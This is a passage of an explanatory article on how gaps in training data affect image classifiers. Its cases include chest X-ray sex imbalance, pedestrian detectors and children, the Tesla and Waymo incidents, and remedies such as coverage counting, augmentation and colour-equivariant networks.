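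The misses mattered because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. The drop in accuracy for each colour was only weakly related to how well the Mahalanobis score detected that colour.

Some gaps are easier to detect. The same method scored above 95% when the unfamiliar object was a colour chart next to the lesion, whatever the chart's colour. A developer who tested a detector only on colour charts would greatly overestimate how well it detects ink. Checking a detector properly requires examples from the gap, which the developer could also add to the training set.

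### How much depends on the tolerance

Rouhani and Tsotsos conclude that the usefulness of any generalisation is "completely dependent on the acceptable system error". They are right that no accuracy is good or bad in itself. They point out that mistakes in photo-sharing or casual translation do almost no harm, whereas many applications that affect human life need even lower error rates than the brick sorter.

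Whether a network's generalisation is useful also depends on how often it receives inputs from the gap in its training data. For example, a network might get 3% of covered inputs and 92% of gap inputs wrong on a task that tolerates an error of 5%. If gap inputs make up 1% of all inputs, the total error is 3.9% and the network is acceptable, but if they make up a third, the total error is 33%. The network could still be useful in the second case if it reliably passed gap inputs to a person, since it would then answer two thirds of all inputs with an error of 3%.

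The claim also implies that generalisation is either useful or useless, which makes sense only for a system that works alone. Partial generalisation can reduce how much new data a developer has to collect, as it probably did for the model that improved at counting coloured blocks after only 800 examples. It can also save work for a person who checks every answer. If a network gets 99% of yellow bricks right, it can't run the sorter alone, but someone checking a small order would have to correct only about one label in a hundred.

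## Failures in medicine, driving and face analysis

When a system fails in a hospital or on a road, missing training data is only one possible cause. Its designers may never have required it to handle that kind of case. The sensor may not have captured enough information to determine the right answer, as with the overhead camera that can't tell a flat LEGO plate from a taller brick. Or the training set may have included plenty of similar cases, but with the wrong labels. Collecting more examples fills a gap in the data but does little about a blurred picture, so it matters which fault caused the failure.

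### Changing the sex ratio of chest X-rays

The clearest evidence comes from retraining a medical network on real images while varying who is in the training set. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained a network to detect 14 conditions, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. The male and female sets had the same number of images of each disease, so neither gave a network more cases to learn from. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

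The researchers scored the networks by AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how reliably a network ranks X-rays with a disease above those without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

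When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the network did about as well on each sex as a network trained on that sex alone. Replacing half the men with women therefore improved results for women without detectably worsening them for men. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection, CheXpert, which has 224,316 X-rays.

This design rules out most other explanations because it compares different networks on the same patients, X-rayed on the same machines. If women's X-rays were harder to read, they would be harder for both networks. The labels are a slight complication because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. If those reports describe a condition differently in men and women, a network trained on one sex would learn the wrong conventions for the other, but the cause would still be that the training set left out the other sex.

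Statistical significance shows that the drop was real but not how large it was, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many more patients a network would misdiagnose. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a study of COVID-19 screening, suggests that differences in body size and the presence of breasts might lead to different postures, or to features that a network mistakes for signs of disease.

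Many developers could not have run even a simple check for this gap. Larrazabal and colleagues noted that most comparable public collections did not record patients' sex. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on certifying such systems did not explicitly list sex among the characteristics developers should describe.

### When the disease is more common in one sex

Larrazabal and colleagues kept the diseases equally common in both sexes, so their networks couldn't use a patient's sex to predict the diagnosis. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* varied how much more common a disease was in men. Its networks detected the disease in photoacoustic images, which are made by sending light into tissue and recording the sound it produces. In one training set the disease was equally common in men and women. In others it was two or five times as common in men, and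 in the most extreme set only men had it.

The extreme training set includes women and sick patients but no sick women, so a network can lower its training error by treating signs of being female as evidence of health. As its title indicates, the study attributes sex bias to this kind of shortcut. A developer who counted the men and women in such a set might find equal numbers and see nothing wrong. The test pool had only 40 cases, enough to reveal a large bias but not to measure it precisely.

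The history of a field also can't be used to predict which group will fare worse. Medical research relied mainly on male patients for a long time, yet *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that detection from brain scans worked better for women.

Retraining a network many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers more often train on data from one source and test on data from another. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review, lists fields where this has revealed a drop in performance, including chest X-rays, brain scans, retinal images and dermatology. A drop shows that the two sources differ in some way that affects the network's performance. But two hospitals usually differ in several ways, such as their patients, their machines and the doctors who wrote the labels. Without further tests, researchers can't attribute a drop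 in accuracy on another hospital's skin photographs to skin tones missing from the training data, or to any other single gap.

### Pedestrian detectors and children

An audit tests a finished system on separate groups without retraining it. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street photographs. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

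The difference of 20.1 is in percentage points, although Li and colleagues write it as "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the detectors missed children about 85% more often than adults. Averaging over all eight also conceals a large difference between two types of detector:

| Detectors | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for objects in general | 9.3% | 34.9% | 25.5 points | 3.7 |
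| Four designed for pedestrians | 38.2% | 52.9% | 14.8 points | 1.4 |
| All eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points | 1.8 |

The detectors that performed better overall had more unequal miss rates. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults (5.1%), but its miss rate for children was 26.6%, more than five times as high.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are hard to detect because they look small in photographs. The boxes around children, like those around the pedestrians that every detector missed, were at most 400 pixels high and 200 wide. If this explanation is right, camera resolution is part of the problem, because a small figure gives the detector fewer pixels to work with, and a sharper camera might help.

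Children were also rare in the test photographs, making up 591 of the 20,115 labelled pedestrians (2.9%). They were probably scarce in the training photographs too, if those came from similar streets. Small size and scarcity in training would each lead detectors to miss more children. Comparing children with adults who are equally tall in the picture would help to separate the two causes. If the detectors still missed a larger share of the children, small size could not be the whole reason. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse performance on children, and considered both training sets and algorithms as possible sources of bias.

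Scarcity does not explain every difference in the audit. In the one collection with labels for skin tone, 22% of the labelled pedestrians had dark skin, but the detectors missed similar shares of dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians (29.7% and 30.2%). In the night-time collection from European cities, women outnumbered men (1,318 to 1,265), yet seven of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. If the training photographs had a similar mix, a shortage of women did not cause this difference, but a shortage of some unlabelled kind of clothing or lighting might have.

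The detectors' average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the labelled children appeared at night, so the 63.2% figure is uncertain by several percentage points. Night photographs contain less information, and the detectors may also have trained on fewer of them, so here too the sensor and the training data are both plausible causes.

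### Commercial face analysis

Checking a program's accuracy on one attribute at a time, such as gender or skin tone, can miss failures on a combination of attributes. A 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, cited by Larrazabal and colleagues, found that commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a picture of their face misclassified women with darker skin more often than any other group.

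Suppose a program gets 30% of darker-skinned women wrong and 2% of everyone else, and the four combinations of gender and skin tone are equally common in the test. The error rate is then 16% for all women and 16% for everyone with darker skin, and neither figure shows the 30% error rate for darker-skinned women. Likewise, the small average differences that Li and colleagues found by gender and by skin tone don't rule out a larger one for, say, dark-skinned women.

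An audit of this kind needs only the program's answers, so outsiders can carry it out without the company's help. But the answers alone don't show what caused the errors. Photographs of darker-skinned women might have been rare in the training data, badly exposed, or more often mislabelled, and an outsider would see the same errors in each case.

### A truck crossing the road

Crash investigators have much more information about a single failure. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S hit a trailer that a truck was pulling across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. He had been using Autopilot, which controlled the car's speed and kept it in its lane. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

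The official explanations of the failure concern what the system was designed to do, although it looks like a gap in the viewpoints covered by the training data. A car following traffic mostly encounters trucks from behind, and this one was side-on. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash* reproduces the board's finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path. The car therefore gave no warning and did not activate its emergency brakes.

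The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated separately and found no defect. According to its *Investigation PE 16-007*, automatic braking systems in cars up to the 2016 model year were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to work reliably when another vehicle crossed the car's path.

Tesla instead said that Autopilot's sensors did not detect the white trailer because it disappeared against the bright sky, according to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer*. Both explanations can be true. If poor contrast was the only problem, the car should have braked for a dark trailer in the same place, but if the system wasn't designed for crossing vehicles, the colour might have made no difference.

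Neither explanation covers what the training data contained. The specification may also have led to a gap in that data, because engineers who don't expect a system to brake for crossing trucks have little reason to collect side views of them. But adding those pictures would not have prevented the crash unless the engineers had also designed the car to brake when it detected a crossing truck.

Drivers could also use the system on roads it was not designed for. Robert Sumwalt, the safety board's chairman, told reporters that the system "worked as designed" but was meant for limited tasks in a limited range of environments, BloombergNEF reports. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on this kind of road, which had occasional intersections, but the software let them use it there at up to 90 miles an hour. Restricting where the system would operate could have prevented the crash without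 any change to the training data.

### Closed lanes and a good safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise signs closing the entry ramps. The other seven happened on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

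Waymo said that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. More training examples might help a car recognise construction zones, but they might not fix a car that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else, because that fault is in how the car weighs one danger against another. Waymo left the form's space for describing the cause blank.

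Waymo reported more specific faults in two other recalls. Its cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Some stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars responded to the hazard at first in both cases, so they seem to have recognised an unusual scene and then handled it wrongly.

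Waymo's remedy for the construction zones doesn't reveal the cause either, because the company changed several things at once. It made its cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. If the incidents had stopped, outsiders couldn't have known which change was responsible.

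The incidents continued. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later filing that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed lanes and fail to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

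Waymo's crash record over the same period was good. According to the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An insurance institute's study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction varied by city, at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

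Waymo's good safety record is compatible with the November construction-zone incidents for two reasons. An average can hide a high error rate in a rare group, and the crash rate leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that drives past workers at speed without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the company's record, so the mistake that led to the ban would show up in the crash rate only after someone had been hurt.

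The crash record may also provide little evidence about freeway safety. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so many of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

### Why a case report seldom settles the cause

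In its explanation, Waymo did not say that its training data lacked construction zones, and Sataua mentions years of autonomous freeway driving before the passenger service began. The data might still have lacked certain layouts of cones, or construction work at certain times of day. To find out, an investigator would have to search the training set for similar scenes, and outsiders rarely have access to it. Finding none would not prove that the gap caused the failure, since networks handle some missing cases well.

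A single incident also combines many conditions. The Florida trailer was white, side-on and in front of a bright sky. We can't tell from the crash which of these mattered, because no one repeated the drive with only one of them changed.

Incident reports also leave out successes, because people investigate drives that went wrong and seldom count the rest. Thirteen entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of 50% if Waymo's cars had encountered 26 construction zones, or 0.1% if they had encountered 13,000. Only the 50% rate would suggest that the cars had failed to learn what a construction zone looks like. Sackett found the same selection bias in hospital samples.

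In their audit, Li and colleagues counted the children that the detectors found as well as those they missed. In 30 of 32 comparisons (eight detectors on four collections), the miss rate was significantly higher for children than for adults. This is strong evidence of a persistent weakness, which no single crash could provide. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because children differ from adults in size, height and probably behaviour, as well as in how often they appear in training data.

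A company with its own recordings could get further. It could replay an incident in simulation and change one condition at a time, such as the trailer's colour or the position of the cones. If the car detects the hazard but its planned route stays the same, the fault is in the decision rather than in recognition. If the car doesn't detect it, the company could train two copies of the network, adding scenes of that kind to one training set and the same number of ordinary scenes to the other, and test both on incidents that neither had seen. As in Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment, the test cases would stay fixed and only the training set would change, so a clear advantage for the first copy would be good evidence that the training data had a gap.

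## Tests of ways to close or expose a gap

A developer who suspects a gap can count the training examples, collect or create the missing ones, or choose a network that needs fewer examples. Each method suits only some gaps, and nearly all require someone to name the attribute first.

### Counting examples of each combination

Suppose a brick company has 630 labelled training photographs and wants at least 30 examples of every group:

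| | Upright | On its side |
|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 200 | 40 |
| Red, large | 150 | 10 |
| Blue, small | 120 | 12 |
| Blue, large | 90 | 8 |

Each value on its own has enough examples, including "on its side", which has 70. But only 20 pictures show a blue brick on its side, and only 18 show a large brick on its side.

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to find such shortages automatically. They describe a group by a pattern, such as "blue, on its side, any size". A pattern is uncovered if fewer examples match it than the threshold. An uncovered pattern is maximal if removing any one condition leaves a pattern with enough examples. "Blue, on its side" is maximal, since there are 230 blue bricks and 70 bricks on their side. "Red, large, on its side" matches only ten pictures but isn't maximal, because "large, on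 its side" matches only 18. The table contains five uncovered patterns, and the method reports the two maximal ones: blue bricks on their side and large bricks on their side.

A search can start with the broadest patterns and skip all the more specific versions of any uncovered pattern, because adding a condition never increases the number of matching items. If "any" counts as an option for each attribute, the table has 27 patterns, and the five car attributes used earlier (model, viewpoint, colour, lighting and weather) have about 1.2 million. Asudeh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can list the maximal uncovered patterns quickly in every case, because there can be too many. In their worst case, 20 items with 20 yes-or-no attributes have 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns, though real datasets usually have far fewer.

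One new picture can count towards several patterns, so twelve photographs of large blue bricks on their side would bring both reported patterns up to 30. Bringing every full combination of colour, pose and size up to 30 would require 60 photographs. The difference grows quickly with more attributes. For the cars, 30 examples of each value require at least 8,430 pictures, 30 of each pair of values require at least 84,300, and 30 of each full combination require about 21 million. A developer therefore has to decide how many attributes to combine. Finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a faster, approximate method.

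The threshold of 30 is a rule of thumb from survey statistics, where a common recommendation is 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup. It fitted Asudeh and colleagues' experiments, which included a table of criminal records, but a network that has to tell 819 bricks apart may need many more examples. A person also has to choose the attributes and rule out combinations that don't occur. The method can't report that the sun's position never changes in the data unless someone has listed it as an attribute.

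### Counting when the pictures have no labels

Most photographs come without labels for colour, pose or the sex of the person shown. An existing network can label them, but it may have gaps of its own. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) ran DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on 3,000 photographs, 20 of which showed women. It identified gender correctly 96.5% of the time, but only 8% of the faces it labelled as female belonged to women. Anyone relying on its labels would have greatly overestimated the number of women in the collection.

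Mousavi and colleagues instead paid people to look at up to 50 photographs at once and say whether any showed a woman. The algorithm discards the whole set if the answer is no, and otherwise splits it in half for further questions, stopping once it has found enough women. In a live test on 1,522 photographs, 215 of them of women, the algorithm needed 71 to 75 questions to establish that at least 50 showed women, compared with 284 to 386 when people were asked about one photograph at a time.

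Proving a shortage takes more work than ruling one out, because the missing examples might be among the pictures nobody has checked. For the collection with 20 women among 3,000 photographs, the method needed 221 questions. Each question costs five or ten cents per person who answers it, so the total is still low.

Counting labels also misses any value that nobody has used as a label. If no picture is labelled "snow", a table of the existing labels has no row for it. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) propose writing an ontology, a structured description of a domain and its characteristics, before looking at the data, and then comparing the training pictures with it. Their proof of concept uses one ontology for emergency road vehicles and another for image quality. This method can expose a value with no examples,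 provided the people who wrote the ontology thought of it.

### Restoring a few missing examples

The simplest remedy for a known gap is to collect the missing data. Mousavi and colleagues tested this with a network that detects drowsy drivers by telling open eyes from closed ones. They trained it on 26,480 infrared pictures of eyes, leaving out everyone who wore glasses. Its average accuracy was 91.5% overall but 81% on people with glasses.

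They then added 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 pictures of people with glasses to each of the two classes, retraining the network each time. The difference in accuracy shrank as they added more. Even the largest addition, 200 pictures in total, made up less than 1% of the training set.

A second test used a gender classifier trained on 7,055 photographs of white people. Its accuracy on Black people was about one percentage point below its overall accuracy, and adding photographs of Black people to the training data brought the difference close to zero. This result is weaker evidence because the original difference was so small.

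Both experiments changed the training data deliberately, so they give stronger evidence about cause than an audit of a finished system could. But the eye pictures came from only 37 people. If some people appeared in both the added pictures and the test, the network may have improved partly by learning their eyes, and a driver with different glasses might benefit less. A developer who repeats the experiment should test on people who contributed no training pictures.

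A few hundred pictures also won't always be enough. Glasses change a small part of an otherwise familiar image, while a brick lying on its side looks different all over. The change is also different for each of the 819 models, so even 20 examples of each would come to more than 16,000 pictures.

### Altered copies of existing pictures

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures a developer already has. To fill a gap in hue, for instance, a developer can randomly change the colours of each copy, a method called colour jitter. Lengyel and colleagues tested it on eight photograph collections by shifting the hues of the test pictures all the way round the colour circle. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all the shifts for three of the collections. The "colour-sharing" network is described below.

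| Collection | Ordinary network, original colours | Ordinary network | Colour-sharing network | Ordinary network with jitter | Colour-sharing network with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 66.8 | 13.4 | 33.3 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Car models | 76.5 | 55.6 | 68.2 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

Jitter removed nearly all of the loss. But when the same researchers asked networks to name a digit's colour as well as the digit, jitter made the task practically impossible, because it could turn a red digit green and leave the label as "red". A developer who recolours a picture to fill a gap in colour names needs to change the label too.

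The alteration also has to match the gap. AugMix, a popular method that blends several distorted versions of a picture, raised accuracy on the hue-shifted flowers only from 13.4% to 16.0%. But it helped more in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, where Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the colours of test photographs paler. On one collection, Caltech-101, AugMix lowered the error from 56.3% to 35.5%, which was better than any of the specially designed networks they compared it with.

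Training on rotated copies has a similar limit. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained this way were very robust when the whole picture turned, but less robust when only the object turned and the background stayed upright. Rotating a photograph of a lorry also tilts the road, so the copies never show a tilted lorry on a level road. The networks were least robust when the object turned in depth, especially at 90 degrees.

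In *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, Rouhani and Tsotsos argue that augmentation has side effects developers often ignore. Rotating a picture also changes the direction of the light, which matters if a system has to interpret shadows. Shifting an object within the frame changes its surroundings, which networks also learn from. They did not measure these side effects, but Yang and colleagues' results include an example. Colour jitter raised the error on darkened pictures from 36.8% to 63.6% in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, although it lowered the error in the other five collections. A developer who adds altered copies should therefore test attributes that the copies were not meant to change.

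Rouhani and Tsotsos also complain that developers seldom choose augmentations by analysing what a dataset lacks. This is a fair criticism of common practice but not of augmentation itself, because a developer who has found a gap in hue can choose colour jitter for that reason.

### Rendered and generated views

Rouhani and Tsotsos conclude that augmentation cannot fill in a missing pose unless it uses some information about what the hidden surfaces look like. A 3D model provides that information. Abbas and Deny considered training on rendered objects, but said this would need a very large collection of high-quality 3D models, which did not yet exist.

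This is a much smaller obstacle for a company that makes its own products. A brick company could render sideways views from its own 3D models and add them to the training set. In the 2026 test of counting coloured blocks, fine-tuning on program-generated objects greatly improved a model's score.

The test pictures were also rendered, so that improvement doesn't show that training on rendered views fixes the same gap in photographs. A network could learn to recognise sideways bricks from the renderer's lighting and plastic texture, then fail on photographs. The improvement may still carry over, since Kortylewski and colleagues found similar patterns of failure across viewpoints with artificial faces and real photographs. To check, a developer could photograph a few dozen real bricks on their sides and use the photographs only for testing.

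A generative network can also produce new views of an object without a 3D model, by inferring the hidden side from what it has learned about other objects. Rouhani and Tsotsos accept that this may work when the generator has been trained on enough views and the surfaces continue smoothly, but they note that the lighting does not change to match the new view. How accurate the invented surface must be also depends on the task. Plausible tail lights are good enough for teaching a network to tell cars from lorries, but wrong ones would be worse than none for teaching it to tell one car model from another, because the network would learn to associate them with that model.

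### Building colour into the network

A convolutional network slides the same filters across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn a shape separately for each place. Lengyel and colleagues extended this idea to hue. Each filter in their network's first layer has three copies, with the red, green and blue weights shifted round by one channel from each copy to the next.

Suppose one filter responds to red light and its copies respond to green and to blue. A pixel from a red brick, with camera values of 0.9 red, 0.1 green and 0.1 blue, produces the responses 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A matching pixel from a green brick produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, which are the same numbers shifted one place along. Later layers use the same weights for each place, so what they learn about the shape of red bricks also applies to green ones. The position of the strongest response still records the colour. A network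 with this property is colour-equivariant, whereas one that discards the colour is colour-invariant.

Ignoring colour hurts accuracy when colour is part of the label. Lengyel and colleagues' network scored 91.4% on the coloured digits with many scarce classes, while two networks that ignored colour scored 24% and 29%. Those two could often identify the digit but not whether it was red, green or blue.

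When colour has nothing to do with the label, tracking it wastes part of the network. In another test, each digit had its own typical hue, and the researchers gradually increased the random variation around it. Once the spread reached about 48 degrees of the colour circle, the version that discarded colour did better than the one that kept it.

Colour-equivariant networks classify some simple pictures very accurately in hues missing from their training data. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, an ordinary network misclassified 57.4% of digits in unfamiliar hues, compared with about 2% for the colour-equivariant networks. On simple 3D shapes, the error fell from 51.3% to almost zero.

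The results on photographs are weaker. In the table above, sharing filters across hues recovered only part of the lost accuracy. An ordinary network with colour jitter did better than colour sharing without jitter on all eight collections, and combining the two beat jitter alone on six. One reason for the partial recovery is that three copies cover only three hues, 120 degrees apart. On the flowers, accuracy peaked at those three shifts and was lower between them. Yellow is about 60 degrees from red, so it falls halfway between two copies.

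Adding more copies narrows the spacing but takes more computation. With three copies and filters three pixels wide, a layer already does about four times as many multiplications. Researchers usually make the network narrower to keep the number of weights the same, which can lower accuracy when colours hardly vary. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* also tested a version designed for changes in saturation, the strength of a colour. On ordinary Caltech-101 photographs, this version's error was 41.6%, compared with 32.7% for a standard network.

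Saturation and brightness are harder to build into a network than hue, because they have a lowest and a highest value instead of forming a circle. Earlier designs cut off any value that passed the end of the scale, which lost information. Yang and colleagues place each value on a circle, so that moving round it raises the brightness to its maximum and then lowers it again. When they shifted hue, saturation and brightness together on the simple 3D shapes, an ordinary network's error was 55.4%, the earlier design's was 9.8%, and theirs was zero.

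A medical test shows why the choice of attribute matters. Yang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of tissue from three hospitals and tested them on images from another:

| Network | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.9% |
| Shares filters across hue | 27.5% |
| Shares filters across saturation | 12.1% |
| Shares filters across hue, saturation and brightness | 20.0% |

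The researchers attribute the result to saturation, which varied unevenly across the dataset. A developer who had guessed hue instead would have gained almost nothing. Building in all three properties helped less than building in saturation alone, probably because the network had to divide the same number of weights among them.

Like augmentation, this kind of design works only for changes that software can calculate from the picture itself, such as changes in hue, brightness or in-plane rotation. No arrangement of filters can supply the far side of an object, because it can't be calculated from the picture.

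### Writing the gaps down

Rouhani and Tsotsos suggest that every training or test set should come with a "Bias Breakdown", a table of possible sources of bias that starts with Sackett's catalogue. For each source, the developer records whether it is relevant, whether better sampling could deal with it, and how much the remaining bias might affect the system, given how much error is acceptable for its task.

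Rouhani and Tsotsos proposed the Bias Breakdown but did not test it. Its usefulness also depends on the accuracy of its estimates. Their thought experiment estimated that a missing green would add no error, but the reasoning was unsound. Repeating this estimate in a Bias Breakdown would reassure readers about a gap that could affect a sixth of all bricks. Measured figures would be safer. Asudeh and colleagues suggest including uncovered patterns in a dataset's "nutritional label", which software could fill in from the data.

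Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. The data used to develop them must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also reflect the places and settings where the system will operate. Developers must examine the data for possible biases, identify gaps that would prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle rules, and a brick sorter would not normally count as high-risk.

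The Act does not give a number for "sufficiently representative". A developer could defend using thirty examples of each value, each pair of values or each full combination, but for the cars the number of pictures required would range from about 8,000 to 21 million.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. By December 2026 the duty had therefore applied for four months at most, too short a time for anyone to have measured its effect.

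Showing that documentation improves systems would require comparing similar systems built with and without it, and neither the Bias Breakdown nor Article 10 rests on such a comparison. The drowsiness experiment shows that filling a known gap can help, but not that a developer who has to describe a gap will go on to fill it. The case for documentation is that it makes developers look for gaps and gives buyers or regulators something to check.

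### Matching the remedy to the gap

The choice of method for filling in a missing value depends mainly on whether software can calculate the missing pictures from existing ones. If it can, as with hue or in-plane rotation, altered copies are easy to make and have the best results on photographs. If the missing pictures would show new surfaces, the developer has to take new photographs or render the pictures from a 3D model. A network that must report the missing value also needs correctly labelled examples of it, however the developer obtains the pictures.

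When the training data lacks a combination, new pictures should cover as many different pairings as possible, and a picture that fills several gaps is more useful than one that fills a single gap. A colour-equivariant network can apply what it learns about shapes in common colours to the same shapes in rare colours, and using separate networks for separate attributes may also help.

Most of these remedies fail when the attribute is unknown, because a developer can't count, collect or build in something that nobody has identified. Having the system decline uncertain inputs gives limited protection, since its confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar pictures. People can sometimes spot the attribute by looking at the pictures. Mousavi and colleagues describe an earlier method in which people view random samples from a collection and say what the pictures have in common, which can reveal, for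 example, that all the aeroplanes face right.

Testing on data from a different source, such as tissue from a new hospital, can also reveal a problem before anyone has thought of saturation. The developer can then compare the two hospitals' images and list the differences to investigate.
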